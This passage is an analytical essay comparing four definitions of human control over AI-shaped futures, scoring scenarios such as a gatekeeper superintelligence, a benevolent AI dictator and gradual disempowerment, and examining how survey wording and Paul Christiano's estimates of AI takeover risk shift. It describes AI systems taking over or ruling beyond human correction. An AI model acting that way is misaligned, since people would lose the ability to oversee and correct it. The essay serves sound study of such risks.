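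A more plausible version disqualifies a future only if the decision closed to people is one they would need to reopen the others. For example, a tenant who may redecorate every room but never move out is in a worse position than one who may move out but not repaint the kitchen. The gatekeeper passes this version for ordinary politics, because people can still repeal their laws and replace their governments, but fails it for anything that only another superintelligence could change, perhaps including the gatekeeper itself.

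The cut-off can also change the answer. The table shows whether humans count as being in control when the chart maker sets the minimum score at 0.5 or 0.9.

| How the chart maker treats the forbidden decision | Score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal decisions | 0.9 | In control | In control |
| Ten of nineteen equal decisions | 0.47 | Not in control | Not in control |
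| Weight of 0.3 | 0.7 | In control | Not in control |
| Weight of 0.6 | 0.4 | Not in control | Not in control |
| Disqualifying | 0 | Not in control | Not in control |

How much control people have lost to the gatekeeper also depends on the baseline. They have lost one option compared with today, but have kept nearly everything compared with a world in which somebody's superintelligence has taken over. Preventing such a takeover may be why they built the gatekeeper.

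The gatekeeper's world belongs near the human end of an axis for how people govern themselves. It belongs around the middle of an axis for the long-run direction of civilisation, because people can still choose among a vast number of futures but cannot reach any that need a new superintelligence. A chart with only "yes" and "no" columns should put it under "yes" for self-government and note the limit on new superintelligence as an exception. Neither column describes it well for long-run direction.

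### What a position on the axis can mean

A position can record a yes or no, a rank, or a measured amount, and each supports different conclusions. A chart drawn as a smooth line appears to show measured amounts, even if its maker intended only a ranking.

Anthropic's figures on its own research from a single summer show how much a yes-or-no rule can hide. AI's share of the same work is zero if only tasks with no human involved count, 26 percent if tasks that Claude "leads" count, and more than 90 percent if tasks where Claude does large pieces under close direction also count.

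A ranking is more informative, but it doesn't give the distances between futures. Suppose a chart places five futures at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 on a ten-point axis. Three form a group at the low end and two at the high end. Moving them to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 keeps the order and removes the groups. If the axis only shows which futures have more human control than others, both charts are equally accurate. Globaia's conclusion that most futures involve surrendering control comes from how they cluster, so it needs either meaningful distances or a stated cut-off.

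Even a ranking of worlds by human control may leave some pairs unranked. In one world people choose their laws but an AI chooses which technologies to develop, and in another it is the other way round. Neither world has more human control until somebody decides how much laws matter compared with technology, but a chart maker who places both on a single line has to rank them anyway.

To say that people have twice as much control in one future as in another, a chart maker needs a unit and a true zero. Empowerment, measured in bits, has both, but it ignores whether the options are worth having. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them:

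*G*(*t*) = *C*(AI, *t*) − *C*(control, *t*)

It then warns that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap is only a conceptual shorthand until both are defined in the same units. A trend in the gap wouldn't supply a cut-off either, because the gap can widen while safeguards still have a comfortable margin, or stay the same when the arrangement is already unsafe.

Some kinds of control have a natural cut-off. If two shareholders disagree and a majority of shares decides, the one whose stake falls from 51 to 49 percent loses the vote, and a further fall to 20 percent changes nothing. A chart that showed influence as proportional to share would make the second loss look much bigger than the first. Most of what people mean by control over the future has no natural cut-off, so any cut-off is the chart maker's choice.

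### Indicators that could replace guesses

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Their economic indicators include AI's share of GDP, counted apart from both labour and capital, and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AIs make. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AIs, and how common and deep people's relationships with AIs are. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether humans can still understand it.

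No published series appears to cover the whole list. Anthropic's index is similar to a measure of the share of decisions AIs make, but it covers one kind of work at one company, which graded itself. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is relevant to culture, but it doesn't measure how much of a society's culture comes from AI. Economists have long measured labour's share of income, but ordinary national accounts don't separate what AI earns from other income on capital. If a firm replaced half its staff with AI, its wage bill would fall and its profits might rise, but the accounts would look much the same if it had bought conventional machinery instead.

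Several of the indicators would also need a baseline and a rule for deciding who is in control before anyone could use them on a control axis. Tax codes were too complicated for most citizens long before AI, so a measure of legal complexity has to start from that level. AI's share of GDP would rise by the same amount whether or not the machines did what voters wanted. How well democratic procedures influence outcomes is the indicator closest to control itself, but it is probably the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to estimate what would have happened if people had voted differently.

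## The same scenarios sorted under each definition

The table below sorts the nine test scenarios under all four definitions. The baseline, the kind of decision and the period stay the same throughout, so that a scenario changes category only because the definition has changed. The baseline is a society that fully governs itself. The table covers control over how society is run, not over private life or the very long run, and describes each world once it has settled down. The choices people made when they built an AI don't count towards human control.

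"Some humans" means any person or group, from a single ruler to a whole electorate. "Most humans" means people in general, acting through a shared procedure such as voting. Each cell gives the verdict for some humans, then for most humans. "Yes" allows a narrow exception, such as the gatekeeper's ban on a second superintelligence. "Partly" means people control a good deal but lack control over something important. "Open" means the description gives no basis for an answer, and an asterisk marks an answer that depends on a detail the description leaves out.

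| Scenario | Formal authority | Effective steering | Counterfactual influence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | Yes / open | Yes / open | Yes / open | Yes* / open |
| Benevolent dictator | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Protector god | Yes / yes* | Partly / partly* | Partly / partly* | Partly / partly* |
| Gatekeeper | Yes / yes* | Yes / yes* | Yes / yes* | Partly / partly* |
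| Libertarian utopia | Partly / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| 1984 | Yes / no | Partly / no | No / no | No / no |
| Prosperous gradual disempowerment | Yes / yes | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Approving council | Yes / open | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Dismissible administrator | No* / no* | No* / no* | Partly / partly | Yes* / yes* |

Some of these verdicts need explaining. People under the protector god usually get their way in ordinary politics and can repeal their own laws, but they can't overrule or dismiss an AI they may not believe exists. In 1984, the bureaucracy achieves its aim, so its officials partly steer, but the rules would be the same whatever any official wanted. In the libertarian utopia, landowners have no way to get back land they have sold.

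The enslaved god scenario is marked open for most humans in every column because neither Tegmark nor Conn specifies who commands the AI. It has an asterisk because it is unclear whether the owners could do without the AI.

It is unclear whether most humans have formal authority through the council, because nobody has specified how members get their seats. If voters elect them, most humans do have it. The answer under the other three definitions would still be no, since a council that can't shape decisions has little control to pass on to its voters.

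The asterisks for the protector god and the gatekeeper mark an assumption that people choose and remove their own governments. Neither AI would necessarily stop a human dictator from taking over a country, and if dictators ruled everywhere, all the answers for most humans would become no.

The classification of the dismissible administrator scenario depends on three missing details. The scenario meets the formal authority definition if the right to dismiss the AI counts as the final say. Citizens steer to some extent if they can give the AI its aims at the start of each term. They can reverse course only if somebody other than the AI sets the civil service's budget and the rules for the next vote.

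A chart maker working from a shorter description may reach different verdicts. Conn's one-line summary of the gatekeeper adds that technological progress is "forever stymied", a far wider restriction than a ban on one kind of machine. Someone using that summary could reasonably change the gatekeeper's first three verdicts from yes to partly.

### How many scenarios count as human-controlled

| Definition | Some humans: yes | Partly | No | Most humans: yes | Partly | No | Open |
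|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Effective steering | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Counterfactual influence | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

If control means formal authority, some humans are clearly in control in six scenarios. Under each of the other definitions, some humans are clearly in control in two. For steering and counterfactual influence, those two are the enslaved god and the gatekeeper. For reversibility, they are the enslaved god and the dismissible administrator.

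Formal authority agrees least with the other definitions. On whether some humans have control, it gives the same verdict as effective steering in four of the nine scenarios, as counterfactual influence in three and as reversibility in two. Any two of the other definitions agree in six or seven. A chart maker's choice between steering and counterfactual influence therefore changes fewer verdicts than a choice between either of them and formal authority. The gap is partly a result of which scenarios are on the list, because the council and the administrator are cases invented to make the definitions disagree.

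Only two scenarios are classified the same way under every definition. The benevolent dictator gets a "no" in all eight verdicts. The enslaved god gets a "yes" for some humans and remains open for most humans.

The answers for prosperous gradual disempowerment and the dismissible administrator change the most between definitions. Replacing formal authority with reversibility changes the first from yes to no and the second from no to yes, both for control by some humans and for control by most. The council and 1984 also change from yes to no, but only for control by some humans.

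### Why the scenarios move

Four of the six scenarios that count as human-controlled under formal authority do not under effective steering. In the approving council and prosperous gradual disempowerment, people still have the right to decide but have lost the influence that usually comes with it. People have lost less influence in the protector god's world, where their laws shape most of ordinary life.

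The administrator scenario changes category because its citizens have influence without signing off on decisions. If the AI wants another term, it has a reason to do what they like. If it doesn't care about staying, they can still replace it with an AI that governs differently. Either way, what citizens want affects how the country is run, though often only after a delay. If the AI makes an unpopular decision in the first month of a five-year term, people may have to live with it for almost five years, which is one reason the scenario is rated "partly" under counterfactual influence.

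The choice between requiring control by some humans and by most humans matters most where a few people rule, as in 1984. In the enslaved god scenario, all four verdicts on whether most humans are in control depend on a missing fact, who gives the orders, so finding that out matters more than choosing a definition of control.

Other scenarios move because people have control now that they can't be sure of keeping. People in the gatekeeper's world steer their own affairs, but no vote can ever lift the one restriction on them. Landowners in the libertarian utopia have authority over their zones only until they sell. By contrast, the administrator's citizens decide little during a term but can take government back at the end of it. Prosperous gradual disempowerment could be a yes in every column if the table described its early years, when firms and governments still needed people.

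### Combining the definitions into one score

A chart maker might try to avoid choosing a definition by averaging all four. The illustrative values below range from 0 to 1. The administrator gets 0.3 for formal authority to reflect the right to dismiss it, and the council gets a little credit on the last three measures because it can refuse a draft.

| | Approving council | Dismissible administrator |
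|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Effective steering | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual influence | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reversibility | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **0.40** | **0.525** |
| **Average with half the weight on formal authority** | **0.60** | **0.45** |
| **Lowest value** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

With equal weights, the administrator's world has more human control. If only the weights change, so that formal authority gets half and each of the others gets a sixth, the council's world has more.

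Let *w* be the weight on formal authority, with the rest divided equally among the other three. The council scores 0.2 + 0.8*w* and the administrator scores 0.6 − 0.3*w*, so their order reverses when *w* passes 4/11, or about 36 percent. Raising the weight from 35 to 37 percent is enough to move the council ahead of the administrator, and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to settle which of those weights is right.

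Equal weights favor what people can actually achieve, because steering, counterfactual influence and reversibility are closely related, often agree, and together get three-quarters of the weight. Someone who thought the real contrast was between having a right and having power might give each side half, and that weighting puts the council first.

Averaging also assumes that the size of the differences between scores is meaningful. Suppose the administrator's 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.35 and 0.5. It still scores higher than the council on steering, counterfactual influence and reversibility, and lower on formal authority. But with equal weights, its average drops to about 0.36, below the council's 0.40. If the scores show only which world ranks higher on each definition, either set of scores is acceptable, and either world can have the higher average.

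Another option is to score each world by its lowest value, on the view that control needs all four properties and a high value for one can't make up for a low value for another. The administrator then leads by 0.3 to 0.2, whatever the weights. This method suits the case of the approving council, because the council's perfect score for formal authority no longer makes up for how little it does.

Ranking scenarios by their lowest value has its own problems, because a single figure determines each scenario's ranking. If the administrator got 0 for formal authority, on the strict ground that no human approves its decisions, its lowest value would be 0 and the council would lead, even though the administrator would still have the higher equal-weight average, at 0.45 to the council's 0.40. The lowest value can also miss large improvements. If the council acquired an expert staff that raised its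 steering and counterfactual influence to 1.0 but left reversibility at 0.2, its average would double to 0.80 while its lowest value stayed at 0.2.

A chart maker can keep the scores separate. Stix and colleagues give severity and persistence an axis each when they classify losses of control. Four values take up more room than a single point, but a reader would see at once that the council has a right it can hardly use.

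### Do most futures surrender control?

Globaia concludes from its chart that most scenarios involve surrendering control. Among the nine test scenarios, "most" means at least five.

If a "no" for some humans counts as surrendered control, the claim fails under formal authority, where only two scenarios qualify, or three if the libertarian utopia, a "partly", is included. The claim holds under each of the other definitions, with exactly five scenarios. For most humans, the claim holds under effective steering, with six scenarios, and under counterfactual influence and reversibility, with five each. Under formal authority in that case, four scenarios are a "no" and two are open, so whether the claim holds depends on who commands the enslaved god and who chooses the council.

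A five-to-four majority can disappear if one verdict changes. For example, if citizens could set the administrator's aims at the start of a term, only four scenarios would get a "no" on whether some humans have control under the effective steering definition.

The word "surrendering" could have the same effect. In the 1984 scenario, people have lost control to a bureaucracy staffed by humans, not to an AI. If only control surrendered to an AI counts, 1984 drops out, and the total for some humans falls to four under both counterfactual influence and reversibility. Globaia's wording doesn't specify whether control must be surrendered to an AI.

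The nine cases can't confirm or refute a claim about futures in general, because they aren't a random sample. Six come from one book, and two were included only to separate the definitions. Without those two, effective steering gives three noes out of seven for some humans, which isn't a majority, while counterfactual influence and reversibility each give four, which is. The count can show only that Globaia's claim depends on the definition of control.

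Globaia's other claim, that the bad scenarios are the ones nobody can reverse, fits the nine cases poorly. Five of them are irreversible, but most people live well in two of those, the benevolent dictatorship and prosperous gradual disempowerment. An enslaved god in the hands of a tyrant could be dreadful for almost everyone, yet the tyrant could reverse it with an order. A chart that counted comfort as a form of control would make these exceptions harder to notice.

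### How wording changes people's estimates

Researchers who ask for probabilities run into the same difficulty. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research organisation AI Impacts (2023) questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One version of a question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another asked for the probability that "human inability to control" future advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. The median answer was 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for the one that mentioned control.

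Those estimates can't both be right. A disaster caused by humans' inability to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two versions of the question, so each individual may have been consistent. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

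The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share answering 10 percent or more passes one half. In the peer-reviewed account of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That 13-point difference is substantial, but it doesn't show that the word "control" made every respondent twice as worried.

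AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median answer of 10 percent to the general question and a mean of 18.3 percent. The general median therefore doubled in fourteen months, just as it had doubled within the 2023 survey when the question mentioned control. Someone who overlooked the difference in wording and compared the 2023 answer to the control question with the 2024 answer to the general one would find 10 percent both times and might conclude that opinion hadn't changed.

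Portfolio gives no separate median for the question about inability to control. It reports a mean of 18.2 percent across all three versions of the question, almost identical to the mean for the general version alone. The other two must therefore have averaged about 18 percent between them. But one could have been well above that and the other well below, so these figures don't show whether mentioning control still raised people's estimates.

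The estimates also have the usual limits of a survey. About 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found participants through academic publications and those companies now publish less. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

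Both versions of the question leave open how severe a disempowerment has to be. A researcher might assign a probability of 3 percent to extinction, 4 percent to brutal rule by AI, and 8 percent to prosperous gradual disempowerment. She should answer 15 percent if she thinks a comfortable loss of influence is as bad as extinction, and 7 percent if she doesn't. A colleague with the same expectations could give the other answer, and a survey would record a disagreement about AI even though the two disagree only about what the words mean.

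Wording had a much larger effect on another part of the same survey. Researchers estimated when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined answer was 2042. When the question was about the automation of every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. The dates ought to be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are 56 years apart, though differences in definitions and question framing may explain some of the gap.

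#### One person's separate answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, addressed the problem in 2023 by answering several questions separately. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
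| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap. Of the 20 percent for mass death, 11 percentage points came from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46 percent combined 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for other ways of ruining the future during a period of rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

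Christiano's estimate of the probability that humans lose control depends on how losing control is defined. It was 22 percent if losing control means that AIs take over, and 46 percent if it means that humanity can no longer repair its future. Scenarios in which most humans were still alive after ten years made up 26 of those 46 percentage points.

Christiano counted a world governed by AI systems as a "takeover" only if people had failed to build systems that shared their values or cared a lot about helping them. A benevolent AI dictator would therefore not count, although it is the only test scenario in which humans lack control under every definition. A chart maker would have to add the probability of benevolent AI rule to the 22 percent before using it as the probability of landing at the low end of a control axis.

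Christiano warned against treating the numbers as precise. He said he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent on another without having learned anything new.

On joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These estimates are for a different question from his earlier 22 percent, which had no end date, so they don't show that he lowered his estimate. They also imply that he expected the risk to grow. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two years is about 11.5 percent, or roughly 6 percent a year.

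Two months later, he gave what looks like a much higher estimate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin also reports that recent evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results by AI systems, had changed his view, so some of the increase is probably real. But he was now estimating the risk of "takeover" rather than "loss of control", and he was choosing between two round numbers. In ratio terms, his earlier estimate of 4 percent was already closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, since 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4.

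His estimates also depend on what he assumes people will do. In the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In 2023 he suggested about 50 percent for a takeover by human-built AI if nobody tried to avoid one, and 15 percent once he allowed for the efforts he expected. Most of the difference between the 15 percent from 2023 and the 50 percent from 2026 comes from the assumption about human effort rather than from greater fear of a takeover.
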